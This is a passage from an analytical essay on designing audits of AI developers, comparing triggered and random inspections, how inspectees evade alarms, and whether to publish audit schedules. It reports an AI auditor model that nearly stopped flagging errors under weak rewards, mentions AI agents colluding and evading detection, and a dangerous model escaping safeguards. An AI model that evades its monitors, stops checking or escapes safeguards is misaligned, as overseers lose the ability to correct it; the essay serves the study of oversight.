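Crackdowns and residual deterrence are poor models for an auditor trying to prevent a catastrophe. In a crackdown, the auditor accepts violations in one group to reduce the total, and residual deterrence needs a steady supply of offenders to catch.

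Ball and Knoepfle's argument for surprise inspections is weak when the disaster to be prevented is rare, even though their result seems to apply because preventing a disaster resembles guarding a plant. The argument depends on a careless inspectee expecting a breakdown before a distant inspection, and someone whose carelessness adds only a 1% annual risk has little reason to expect one. Suppose the interest rate is 10% and carelessness without any inspections would be worth twice as much as diligence. Scheduled inspections would cost 40% more than surprise ones if a careless inspectee could expect a disaster within a year on average, but only about 4% more if the annual risk were 1%.

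The inspectee's ability to hide things before the visit probably matters more. A developer that skipped a safety test in March could run it hurriedly in November if it knew auditors were coming in December. Surprise makes this harder, and so do records the developer cannot alter. An auditor with a reliable log of when each test took place would lose little by announcing its visits in advance.

Varas and colleagues use aviation as an example of safety inspections that should follow a schedule, because the inspector needs to discover hazards in time to act. A crack in a wing can grow even if the airline is honest. AI developers may likewise not know what a new model can do. The best time to find out is before release, when the answer can still change the decision, and the developer needs notice of that review to prepare the model and the staff. A surprise audit is better suited to checking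 whether the developer ran the tests it reported.

An auditor can learn from self-reports about hazards it would not have found itself, but only if inspections back up the reports. Achim and Knoepfle cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. By 2018 the US aviation regulator was letting Boeing certify nearly all of its own work, and a congressional investigation largely blamed the regulator's weak oversight for the crashes.

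Their model also lets the inspector leave a reported breach alone while the firm pays its fines, and it omits any harm the breach might do in the meantime. If a developer reported that a dangerous AI model had escaped its safeguards, the auditor could reasonably suspend the next routine inspection, but someone would have to make sure the developer stopped using the AI model.

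## The case for combining triggers with a random floor

If an auditor investigates only after warning signs, a developer can avoid an audit by showing none. A random floor prevents this by giving every developer some chance of being audited even without warning signs. It also requires more audits, most of them of compliant developers, so the auditor has to work out how high the floor needs to be.

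### Two probabilities

The mixed rule consists of two numbers. After an alert, the auditor carries out a deep audit with probability a1. Without one, it does so with probability a0, which is the random floor. A violator sets off the trigger with probability h, so violating stops paying when

h·a1 + (1 − h)·a0 ≥ p*.

A compliant developer sets off the trigger by mistake with probability f. The expected number of deep audits it undergoes per period is therefore

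f·a1 + (1 − f)·a0.

Inspection is purely random when a1 equals a0 and purely triggered when a0 is zero. The best mixture minimizes the second expression while meeting the first condition.

In the running example, h is 0.5, f is 0.05 and p* is 0.25. Raising a1 by 0.1 adds 0.05 to a violator's chance of a deep audit and requires half an extra audit per 100 compliant developers. Raising a0 by 0.1 adds the same 0.05 but requires 9.5 extra audits. Following up alerts is therefore nineteen times as efficient, so the auditor should follow up as many as it needs to before auditing anyone at random.

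The same order holds whenever h exceeds f. Each audit of a compliant developer buys h/f of deterrence if it follows an alert and (1 − h)/(1 − f) if it doesn't, and the first ratio is then above 1 and the second below it. If h is at least p*, alerts alone are enough. If h is lower, the auditor should follow up every alert and set the floor at

a0 = (p* − h) / (1 − h).

Adding a random floor can deter violations when the trigger is too weak to deter them by itself, as with h = 0.2 and f = 0.01. A floor of 0.0625 is enough for that trigger, and 100 compliant developers then undergo about 7 deep audits per period instead of the 25 that random inspection alone requires.

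### When violators can avoid the alarm

Many enforcement agencies already use alarms to choose what to investigate. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how competition authorities screen bids and prices statistically and begin a forensic audit once suspicious patterns cross a threshold. The paper proposes similar monitoring for groups of AI agents that might collude, and lists agents learning to evade detection as an unsolved problem.

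Suppose a developer in the running example cuts its chance of setting off the trigger from 0.5 to 0.1, while compliant developers still set it off 5% of the time. An auditor that follows up every alert now audits one violator in ten, and a violation earns 6 on average. To restore deterrence, the auditor needs a floor of (0.25 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 1/6. The expected number of deep audits per compliant developer rises to 0.05 + 0.95/6, or about 0.21.

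| Violator's hit rate h | Share of alerts to audit, a1 | Random floor, a0 | Deep audits per 100 compliant developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.06 | 10.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 | 20.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 |

Most of the saving disappears once the hit rate drops below the deterrence threshold. Lowering h from 0.5 to 0.25 adds 2.5 audits, and lowering it from 0.25 to 0.1 adds nearly 16. In the last row, an alert carries no information, so the auditor may as well ignore it.

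The result is the same if a violator can avoid the alarm completely and without effort. It never raises an alert, so only the floor can deter it, and the floor has to be 0.25. The chance of an audit after an alert must also be 0.25, because if it were lower, violators would stop evading the alarm. The best rule therefore ignores the trigger and audits everyone with probability 0.25.

Evasion usually burdens the developer, which might have to spread a training run over several months, rent computing power from a second supplier or withhold information from some of its own engineers. Let e be the amount by which this reduces the developer's payoff, whether or not the auditor catches the violation. A violation with full evasion then earns 10 − e − 40·a0 on average, so the floor only has to be (10 − e)/40 to deter it. The auditor must also deter violators that don't evade, which requires a1 to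 be at least 0.5 − a0.

| Cost of evasion, e | Random floor, a0 | Share of alerts to audit, a1 | Deep audits per 100 compliant developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 13.75 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Each extra unit of evasion cost reduces the number of deep audits needed by 2.25 per period. An auditor can therefore compare spending money on more frequent audits with spending it on making the trigger harder to avoid, for instance by getting computing records from suppliers as well as from the developer.

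The table assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that a developer who hides from the trigger is no harder to catch in a deep audit. If hiding also reduced the audit's chance of finding the violation from 0.8 to 0.5, deterring a developer with free evasion would require a floor of 0.4.

A token floor does little to deter violations in any of these cases. At a0 = 0.05, a violator that fully and freely evades the trigger still makes 8 out of a possible 10. An auditor shouldn't expect a few random audits announced for show to deter a capable evader, although they may be worth having for another reason.

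### What the alarm misses

An auditor that looks only at flagged developers can't tell how well its trigger works. Suppose it audits every alert among 100 developers and finds a violation in four periods out of five, on average. Two developers might be violating, with the trigger flagging half of such cases, or ten might be violating and have learned to avoid the trigger, so that it flags one in ten. In both cases the trigger flags an average of one violator per period, along with four or five compliant developers, so the auditor's records look nearly identical.

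Random audits of unflagged developers show whether alerts fell because developers committed fewer violations or because they got better at evading the triggers. With a floor of 0.1, the auditor would expect to find about 0.8 further violations over ten periods in the first case and about 7 in the second.

Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, measured hit rates differently, by running recorded attacks through intrusion-detection software and counting the alerts. An AI auditor could likewise stage violations and see whether the trigger fires. This is faster than waiting for random audits to find violations, but it tests the trigger only against violations someone has thought to stage.

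Ten periods is a long time to wait, and most AI auditors will have far fewer than 100 developers. With five developers and a floor of 0.1, the auditor would do one random deep audit every two periods on average and learn almost nothing about the hit rate. Sampling works much better within a single developer, where the auditor can draw from thousands of log entries, training runs or model outputs.

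Relying too heavily on suspicion can also hurt the search for an existing violator. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* cites an argument by Press (2009) that uniform random checks can beat checks weighted by threat, because weighted checks keep examining the same people. Suppose one of 100 developers is violating, and there is a 50% chance that it is among ten that look suspicious. The auditor draws one developer at a time, always recognizes the violator when it draws it, and doesn't track which developers it has cleared.

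| Share of audits spent on the ten suspicious developers | Average number of audits to find the violator |
|---|---|
| 10% (uniform) | 100 |
| 25% | 80 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 90% | 456 |

Paying some extra attention to the suspicious ten helps. But auditing them in proportion to their odds of being the violator works no better than giving them no extra attention, and going further does very badly if the violator is one of the other ninety. An auditor with good records can avoid much of this problem by lowering the priority of a developer whose alerts have repeatedly turned out to be harmless, though it would then have to watch for a developer that raises harmless alerts on purpose.

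### Random review of AI outputs

The same design can govern AI models that check other AI models. Agarwal and colleagues propose a version for training a solver and an auditor that flags the solver's answers as wrong. A judge, which might be a person or a structured debate, reviews every flagged answer and reviews each unflagged answer with probability ρ. The random draw happens after the answer and the flagging decision are final, and neither model can see it.

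In the notation above, this policy sets a1 = 1 and a0 = ρ. The random reviews expose the solver to some risk even when the auditor flags nothing, and they let the training process penalize the auditor for errors it missed. Without them, an auditor that never flagged anything could hide every error from the people running the training.

Flagged answers are more likely to be judged than unflagged ones, so Agarwal and colleagues weight each judged answer by the inverse of its chance of review. Suppose the solver gives 10,000 answers and the auditor flags 500, of which the judge finds 300 wrong. With ρ = 0.05, the judge also reviews 475 of the 9,500 unflagged answers and finds 19 wrong. Each of those 19 counts as 20, which gives an estimated 380 unflagged errors and 680 errors in total. The auditor therefore catches an estimated 44% of errors, compared with the 94% that an unweighted count of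 the judged answers would give.

Chance alone could easily move the estimate of 380 by 90 in either direction. At ρ = 0.01, the judge would find only about four unflagged errors, each standing for 100, and the uncertainty would roughly double. The records should also not count unjudged answers as correct.

A floor above zero ensures that some errors are found, but it deters them only if the penalty is large enough and the judge condemns wrong answers sufficiently more often than right ones, after allowing for how often each kind reaches it. An auditor that flagged good answers more often than bad ones could reverse the incentive. In the running example, if a deep audit wrongly convicted 5% of the compliant developers it examined and each lost 40, complying would also carry an expected loss. The floor would then have to rise from 0.17 to about 0.18 in the case where h is 0.1.

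Agarwal and colleagues have not tested this protocol. Their experiments used programming tasks, where they could run every program against a set of tests, so they had no need for random review. The solver and the auditor both started as copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The solver either wrote a program or declined, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or declined.

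Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor nearly stopped looking for bugs as the solver improved. Once correct programs were common, looking for bugs earned too little reward, and at a checkpoint midway through training the auditor declined to look 99.7% of the time. It flagged almost none of the remaining errors. The trained auditor had the same incentive as the inspector in the basic inspection game, who is tempted to stop checking when violations are rare.

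An outer program adjusted the rewards during training, choosing among eight sets, and this cut wrong answers by about half. Much of the gain came from the solver declining more often, and it chose well which tasks to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed on 86% of the tasks it would have declined, compared with 58% of all tasks. On a separate set of recent contest problems, it submitted wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a model trained with a simple fixed reward, but it also solved fewer problems. Each method had only one training run. The results support adjusting the auditor's incentives during training, but they don't show how much a random floor would add.

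### Hiding among low-priority alerts

So far we have treated an alert as a single event that either happens or doesn't. Real systems raise many kinds of alert, and an auditor that can't follow up all of them has to rank them. Computer security researchers have studied this problem in the most detail, starting with hospitals, where staff can open almost any patient's record and some look up neighbours or relatives.

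*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that can inspect one of several targets, such as accesses to particular records. The hospital commits to a probability of inspecting each target, and the employee then picks the most attractive violation. The hospital also chooses how harshly to punish, but harsher punishment makes the workplace more fearful and less productive. Blocki and colleagues want the policy to work even if employees know it.

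Under the best policy in their model, the employee ends up choosing one violation, and every other target gets either no audits or just enough to make it equally tempting. More audits on one target would be wasted, because the employee would choose another. Das and colleagues apply the same pattern to false benefit claims, with audit probabilities that make the various lies equally profitable.

A fixed priority order breaks this pattern. In an AI example, suppose one kind of alert is for skipped safety tests, which gain the violator 10, and another is for late incident reports, which gain the violator 6. Ten false alarms of each kind arrive every period, and the auditor can do five deep audits. A violation always raises an alert of its own kind. The penalty and detection probability are the same as before.

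| Rule for five audits | Chance of an audit after a skipped test | Chance of an audit after a late report | Best available profit from a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped tests first | 0.45 | 0 | 6 |
| Lottery among all alerts | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Three for skipped tests, two for late reports, drawn by lottery | 0.27 | 0.18 | none |

The priority rule audits skipped tests far more often than it needs to and never audits late reports. The same five audits would deter both violations if the auditor divided them properly. Even a lottery that ignores the difference between the two violations does much better than the priority rule.

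*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) was the first analysis of alerts as this kind of game. Unlike in an audit game, nobody knows in advance how many alerts will arrive, and a busy day can exhaust the budget before the defender reaches the lower-priority alerts. The defender therefore chooses the order of priority at random. It can also investigate alerts of the same kind in random order, so that an attacker gains nothing by timing the attack.

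*Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, by Schlenker, Xu and colleagues, develops a similar model with advice from experts at the US Air Force, whose networks generate millions of alerts a day. Automatic screening removes most of them but leaves thousands for a small team of analysts. If the team looked only at alerts from the most valuable systems, an attacker who learned this could attack the less valuable ones indefinitely.

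Tong and colleagues used a simulated network to test a standard ranking, the priority that the widely used intrusion detector Suricata assigns to each kind of alert. Normal traffic raised about 92,000 false alerts in each half-hour period, of which about 48,000 had top priority. In one set of tests the defender could investigate 1,000 alerts, so a defender who followed the ranking would investigate only top-priority ones and miss the four of the study's seven attacks that raised none.

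Suricata's ranking did worse than dividing the budget evenly among the kinds of alert. A policy that Tong and colleagues trained against a simulated attacker cut losses by about half compared with the even division. It lost only about 5% of its performance when the defender misjudged how many attacks the attacker could mount. The policy was only partly random, since the defender always investigated the kinds of alert that normal traffic never raised. Those alerts were the strongest evidence of an attack because they produced no false alarms.

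Evidence from a hospital supports the same conclusion. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff open records about 1.8 million times on a workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) used 28 days of the center's logs to test a policy that randomizes the order in which auditors take the types of alert and caps the effort spent on each type. The caps stop one common type from using up the whole budget. In a sample of 50 employees and 50 patients, with about 420 alerts on average, 90 audits a day were enough to deter every simulated violator. Auditing in order of the violator's potential gain did very poorly, as did the equivalent ranking in a second test on credit card applications.

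These comparisons show what a perfectly informed and calculating attacker could do against each policy. No real employees or hackers took part, and Yan and colleagues chose the gains and penalties themselves. Real violators may not know the ranking, in which case relying on it would do less harm. Tong and colleagues also tested two simpler attackers, one that spread its effort evenly and one that chose the most damaging attacks, and their policy still beat the ranking and the even division.

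The right audit probabilities can be hard to put into practice. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the hospital model to auditors who can each cover only some violations, such as specialists in finance or privacy. Schlenker and colleagues found that a plan can look feasible on average and still be impossible to carry out. For example, if each alert takes an analyst 0.4 of a shift, the hours allow 2.5 alerts per shift, but no analyst can finish more than two, so no random choice among real schedules can average 2.5. An AI auditor whose deep audits take several months would face the same problem on a larger scale.

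The random draw also has to stay secret until the violator has acted. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves that choosing at random which network connections to monitor doesn't help a defender if attackers see each draw before they choose a route. The defender's average result is then an average over fixed arrangements, so always using the best of them would do at least as well. With a floor of 0.25, a developer that could see the draws would comply in the one period in four when an audit was coming and violate in the other three.

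## What happens when developers know the escalation rules

A developer may know that audits happen, how likely they are, what triggers them, or the realized schedule, meaning the actual dates or targets that the lottery has picked. Knowing the realized schedule lets a developer time its violations safely, but knowing only the odds does not, so an auditor deciding what to publish has to consider how much each piece of information would help a violator.

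The table compares two rules from the running example, each barely enough to deter a developer that knows only the probabilities. Under random audits, the auditor visits each developer with probability 0.25. Under triggered audits, the auditor follows up half of all alerts, and a violator sets off an alert half the time.

| What the developer knows | Expected profit per period, random audits | Expected profit per period, triggered audits |
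|---|---|---|
| Only that audits happen (it guesses a probability of 0.1) | 6 | 6 |
| The true probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| The probabilities, and how to avoid the trigger at no cost | 0 | 10 |
| The probabilities and the draws | 7.5 | 5 |

The 6 in the first row reflects a mistake by the developer, because violations actually earn nothing on average. The developer violates anyway, so the auditor spends resources on a deterrent that doesn't work. In the last row, the developer violates only in periods when it knows that no audit will come or that the auditor would ignore an alert.

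### Putting the other side on notice

The commitment models apply only if the developer is in the second row. An announced probability works by changing what the developer expects, so the developer has to hear and believe it. *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (Kilgour and Brams, 1992) compares two games between an inspector and a state that has signed a treaty. When the two choose at the same time, the game has three possible equilibria, and the state isn't certain to comply in any of them. When the inspector first announces how it will inspect and credibly commits to doing so, it can deter violations with certainty, provided an inspection is likely enough to detect a violation. In the running example, the detection probability must be at least 0.2.

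Kilgour and Brams argue that both sides benefit from the announcement, but in the running example only the auditor can gain, because the developer expects 0 either way. Whether the auditor gains depends on H, the harm from an undetected violation. Without an announcement, one developer in ten violates and the expected benefit of the audits only equals their cost, so the auditor expects to lose 0.1H per developer. If the auditor commits to a probability of 0.26, nobody violates and it spends 0.26 per developer on audits. The announcement is therefore worth making if an undetected violation does more than 2.6 times as much harm as a deep audit costs, which is surely the case for most rules worth auditing.

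The auditor could instead commit in private and let developers learn from experience, but experience is unreliable evidence when audits are rare. Suppose a developer thinks the auditor is equally likely to be strict, with an audit probability of 0.4 per quarter, or lax, with a probability of 0.1. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it complies. Even if the auditor is strict, there is a 13% chance that the developer goes a whole year without an audit. The developer would then put the chance that the auditor is strict at only 16%, its estimate would fall to 0.15, and a violation would appear to be worth 4. If the auditor had announced the 0.4 and proved that it was bound to it, a year without audits would not have changed the developer's estimate.

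### When the odds are vague

Tax offices have often preferred to say little about their audit rates, hoping that uncertainty frightens people. In theory, uncertainty can either strengthen or weaken deterrence. Suppose a developer knows only that the audit probability is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.35. If it averages the two, it behaves as it would at 0.25. A developer that fears the worst acts on 0.35 and expects to lose 4 from a violation, so it is deterred more than necessary. An optimist acts on 0.15 and expects to gain 4, so it is not deterred.

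Laboratory results are similarly mixed. In *Institutional Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance*, Alm, Jackson and McKee (1992) had subjects report income and pay tax on it, and in some sessions left them unsure of the tax rate, the fine or the chance of an audit. Uncertainty raised compliance when subjects got nothing in return for their taxes, but lowered it when the taxes paid for something the group shared.

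The same three economists later studied announcements in *Getting the Word Out* (2009). Some subjects knew the audit rate before they filed, and some heard afterwards how many audits had taken place, either from the experimenters or from one another. The effect of what they heard afterwards depended on whether they had known the rate in advance. The economists concluded that a tax office would gain by credibly announcing its audit rates before people file.

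These subjects had small sums at stake and little time to learn. A large AI developer deals with the same auditor for years and can hire the auditor's former staff, so it would probably work out the actual audit rate fairly soon, even if the auditor described it only vaguely. An auditor that relies on vagueness should expect the effect to fade, and the developers most tempted to violate the rules may well be the ones with the lowest estimates of their chance of being audited.

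### Hidden exam questions

An older and better argument for secrecy concerns what the inspector will look at. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates should not know which part of the syllabus an examination would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks when this is right, using the example of police who want to stop speeding but cannot watch every road.

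Suppose an AI developer has to meet ten safety requirements, and the stakes of breaking any one of them are the same as in the running example. The auditor can check only a few of the requirements.

| Requirements the auditor checks | Requirements met if the developer knows which | Requirements met if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 |

With three hidden checks, each requirement has a 30% chance of being checked, which is above the 25% threshold, so the developer meets all ten. With two, the chance falls to 20% and the developer ignores them all. It would then be better to announce which two will be checked, because the developer would meet at least those. Announcing the checks is also better when compliance is expensive for the developer. If breaking a requirement gained it 20, the threshold would be about 42%, and the developer would ignore all ten requirements even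 with three hidden checks. Lazear reaches the same conclusion about schools, arguing that the teacher should announce exactly what the test requires when students find learning difficult.

The auditor can also concentrate its effort, as in an announced crackdown. If it has two checks and announces that it will draw both from a list of eight requirements, the developer meets all eight.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a subtler problem, where the person being judged knows something the judge doesn't. It mentions American law schools, which have enrolled fewer full-time students to raise the median test scores that count in a published ranking. In the paper's model, an agent divides effort between two tasks and finds one slightly easier, but only the agent knows which. The principal, who sets the rewards, wants a reasonable amount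 of effort on both.

Suppose a developer has a budget of 10 to test its models for two dangers, and each unit of testing costs 1 for one danger and 1.1 for the other. If the auditor gives equal credit for both, the developer spends everything on the cheaper testing. The auditor can't correct this by giving extra credit for the more expensive testing, because it doesn't know which one that is. Letting the developer choose between scoring rules doesn't help either. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of simple, fully known rules can get both kinds of agent, those who find the first task cheaper and those who find the second cheaper, to work on both tasks.

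The auditor can, however, announce that a coin toss will decide which danger counts, and keep the result secret until the tests are over. A developer that concentrates on the danger that costs less to test for now earns either 10 or nothing, an average of 5, while one that tests equally for both earns 4.8 for certain. A developer that dislikes risk will give up the average difference of 0.2 for that certainty and test for both.

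The coin toss exposes the agent to more risk, so the principal has to pay it more. It does worse than some transparent rule if the principal knows which task the agent prefers, if the agent doesn't mind risk enough to spread its effort, or if the principal doesn't much need balance. It does better when the agent's preference between the tasks is small. If the more expensive danger cost 3 per unit to test for, an even split would earn only 2.5, and few developers would give up that much for certainty. The coin toss also beats transparent rules when the agent is very averse to risk and the principal can measure performance accurately. Ederer and colleagues consider only simple rules that pay in proportion to measured performance. A complicated published formula could do better still, but people might not understand it.

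A large company with many shareholders may not dislike risk much, which weakens the case for applying this to AI developers. But the managers responsible for testing might dislike risk if their own jobs depended on the result.

The agent knows both possible reward rules and the odds of each, so the scheme the paper calls opaque hides only which rule was drawn. Ederer and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the lottery and hiding its result, which is much the same policy that follows from the commitment models.

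### Secret stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses its own models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and for years it described those models only in broad terms. In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned that full disclosure would let banks choose assets whose risks the models missed.

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, examine this argument. A bank can hold safe assets, which always pass the test, or make risky loans, which it understands better than the regulator does. The regulator's model gives the loans a rough score, and they pass if the score reaches a set mark. If the bank gains u from loans that pass and loses c when it fails, it makes the loans whenever the chance of passing is at least

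c / (u + c).

A bank that knows the model knows how its loans will score, so it makes any loan that will pass, however bad it privately knows the loan to be. If it doesn't know the model, it has to rely on its own judgement, because bad loans are less likely to pass. But it may then become too cautious and refuse to make useful loans.

For example, if u is 1 and c is 3, the bank makes only loans that have at least a 75% chance of passing. Good and middling loans benefit the economy, and bad ones harm it.

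| Loans | Chance of passing a hard test | Chance of passing an easier test |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Middling | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Bad | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If the test is secret and hard, the bank makes only good loans. If it is secret and easier, the bank makes good and middling loans, which is what the regulator wants. If the regulator publishes the easier test, the bank also makes bad loans in the 40% of cases where it can see that they will pass. Leitner and Williams prove the general result that a regulator that can set the pass mark freely does better with a secret model than with a published one.

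Partial disclosure can beat both full disclosure and secrecy. Suppose the bank loses only 0.5 by failing, so it makes any loan with at least a one in three chance of passing. A secret easier test would no longer stop the bad loans. The regulator could use the hard test instead, but that would fail 30% of middling loans. Or it could keep the easier test and tell the bank in advance whenever the score is very high. If 15% of bad loans score that high, a bank that hears nothing knows that a bad loan has only a 29% chance of passing, and doesn't make it. The economy gets a few more bad loans than under the hard test, but also more middling ones. This is worthwhile only if bad loans do limited harm. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure can be best when banks have a large appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls are not very costly.

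The case for secrecy also depends on tailoring the test to each bank. The working-paper version, Leitner and Williams (2020), shows that full transparency beats secrecy when a single pass mark applies to banks that differ enough from one another. A mark that keeps one bank honest would then discourage another from useful business. AI developers range from start-ups to some of the world's largest companies, so a uniform secret standard might well have the same effect on them.

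The Federal Reserve is moving towards disclosing its stress test models. In November 2025 it invited public comment on the models and on a formal process for disclosing them (Federal Reserve, 2025). Its board voted 6–1 in September 2026 to seek comments on the models and scenarios every year and to average each bank's results over two years, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). Barr, as a governor, had objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) that putting the models out for comment would make the tests stagnate.

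Published rules can also become outdated, which is a separate danger from gaming. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* describes the tests that a US regulator ran on the government-sponsored mortgage companies from 2002. The tests never revealed the companies' huge shortage of capital, possibly because the law required the regulator to publish its whole model, and the model stayed the same while the housing market changed. This may be the greater worry for an AI auditor, because a list of triggers that needs a public consultation before each revision would soon fall behind the technology.

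### A firm that knows the dates

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate an inspectee that reports regularly and knows when the inspector will check, a case none of these models covers. Their example is the Digital Services Act, an EU law that makes large online platforms report on how they moderate content. A firm publishes a fairness score for its AI system in each of 12 rounds, which represent six years of half-yearly reports. The true score drifts slightly from round to round. If the auditor audits a round, it learns the true score and compares it with the reported one.

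Because a score based on a sample is never exact, the auditor allows for error. It flags a gap only if it exceeds

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n),

where s is the reported score and n is the number of people in the firm's sample. For a score of 0.5, the allowance is 0.031 with 1,000 people and 0.098 with 100.

The firm follows one of five strategies. It can report the score from two rounds earlier, add 0.05 to the true score every time, or report the best of five estimates. It can also add 0.05 and cut its sample from 1,000 people to 100 whenever the true score is low. If it knows the audit dates, it can report honestly in those rounds and add 0.05 in all the others.

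The auditor has five policies too. In the main runs, the firm knows every scheduled date in advance, including those drawn by lottery. The table compares a firm that adds 0.05 in every round with one that does so only when no audit is due. Exposure measures the harm from false reports in rounds without an audit, calculated as the size of the gap times the number of people in the sample.

| Audit policy | Rounds before the auditor catches a firm that always inflates | Exposure from that firm | Exposure from a firm that inflates only between audits |
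|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | 550 | 550 |
| Every third round | 2.0 | 400 | 400 |
| Four rounds drawn by lottery | 1.3 | 400 | 400 |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample of 500 | 2.0 | 400 | 400 |
| Every fourth round, then every round after a gap above 0.04 | 4.0 | 200 | 500 |

No policy catches the firm that knows the audit dates and inflates only between them. The last row matters most for escalation rules. Escalation cuts exposure to half that of a fixed schedule when the firm inflates every time, but it never starts when the firm knows the dates, because both scheduled audits find an honest report. The auditor then makes only two visits in 12 rounds, and exposure is higher than if it had visited every third round. An auditor that saved money on routine visits because it expected to escalate would therefore have increased exposure.

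Burnat and Davidson then kept the lottery's four dates private. They tested one firm that inflated every report and another that guessed four dates at random and reported honestly on those. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs, the first after an average of 1.3 rounds and the second after an average of 2.1.

That result is less surprising than it looks. A firm that is honest in only four of the 12 rounds escapes only if it guesses which four will be audited, and there are 495 possible schedules. A firm that understood the odds would be more careful and might inflate only one report, which the auditor would catch one time in three. The simulation can't show whether a firm would take that risk, because it assigns no payoffs to either side. With the stakes of the running example and an audit that always finds the gap, inflating one report would lose the firm 6.7 on average, so it would do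 better to be honest.

The firm also never changes its plan during a run. A real firm would count the audits and could cheat safely after the last one, as it could under any fixed quota. On average, 1.6 rounds remain at that point.

As Burnat and Davidson acknowledge, the results are not an equilibrium, and they don't show how often real firms behave in any of these ways. The sizes of the false reports and samples were chosen to make each kind of gaming possible, not taken from any platform's records. The simulation does establish that, with the rest of the policy unchanged, an inspectee's success can depend entirely on seeing the realized schedule.

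### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

An obvious compromise is to publish the probabilities and hide the draw, as Maschler's inspector does with the roulette wheel. The difficulty is keeping the secret. Before a deep audit of an AI developer can begin, auditors need passes, accounts, computing power and often a contract, and any of these can give the date away. Suppose the developer hears about a share ℓ of its audits early enough to comply in time. It violates in every period unless it has had a warning, so it gains 10 when no audit comes and loses 30 on average when one comes unannounced. Violating stops paying when

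(1 − p) × 10 = p × (1 − ℓ) × 30,

which gives a threshold of p = 1 / (4 − 3ℓ).

| Share of audits that leak | Audit probability that deters |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.63 |
| All | 1 |

A few leaks do little damage, but if developers usually know about visits a week ahead, the auditor needs to make more than twice as many. The figures apply only when a warning helps the developer, and for some violations it doesn't. A developer that has already deployed an untested model can't undo that in a week, though it might tidy up the records.

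The auditor can avoid the problem by holding the draw for each quarter's audit after the quarter ends, so there is no result to leak while the developer is deciding whether to violate. Like any audit of a past period, this requires records that the developer can't alter, and it doesn't stop a violation in progress.

### How much to reveal about the triggers

If the auditor publishes the probabilities, a developer can work out how much it would gain by avoiding the trigger, which the auditor might prefer it not to know. In the running example, where the auditor follows up half of all alerts and there is no random floor, avoiding the trigger is worth 10 to a violator. Whether the violator can avoid it depends on what it knows about the trigger itself.

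Some criteria are safe to publish because developers can avoid triggering them only by complying. Guynn, in a paper on bank stress tests posted by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, objects that much of what regulators call gaming can't be told apart from compliance. Drivers who keep just below a posted speed limit are doing what the sign asks. Similarly, an auditor could announce that it investigates whenever a developer starts using a new model internally without a safety test on record at an outside laboratory. The developer can avoid the investigation only by running the test, so the auditor loses nothing by announcing the rule.

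Other criteria let a developer keep violating without setting off the alarm. The sample-cutting firm in Burnat and Davidson's simulation doesn't need to know any audit dates, only the formula for the auditor's allowance. By reporting on 100 people instead of 1,000, it makes the allowance large enough to cover a false report, and it would pass even if the auditor came every round. The escalation policy detects the gap and increases its audits from two to eight, but none of them produces a finding. A minimum sample size catches this firm at its first audit, but it would also fail an honest firm that has only a few hundred users.

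The auditor can publish a list of possible triggers and hide which one is active. Suppose there are three, and avoiding each one reduces a violator's payoff by 3, whether or not the auditor catches the violator. The auditor activates one trigger per period by secret lottery. A violator that knows which one is active gives up 3 to avoid it, while one that doesn't know must give up 9 to avoid all three, or stay exposed to any it doesn't avoid.

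| | Active trigger known | Active trigger hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of avoiding every possible alert | 3 | 9 |
| Random floor, a0 | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| Share of alerts to audit, a1 | 0.325 | 0.475 |
| Deep audits per 100 compliant developers | 18.25 | 4.75 |

Both columns use the same hit rate of 0.5 and false-alarm rate of 0.05 as before. Hiding which trigger is in use cuts the number of deep audits by almost three quarters. Unlike the coin toss in Ederer and colleagues' model, it also works on a developer that doesn't mind risk. Running all three triggers at once would also force violators to avoid all three, but it would raise nearly three times as many false alarms.

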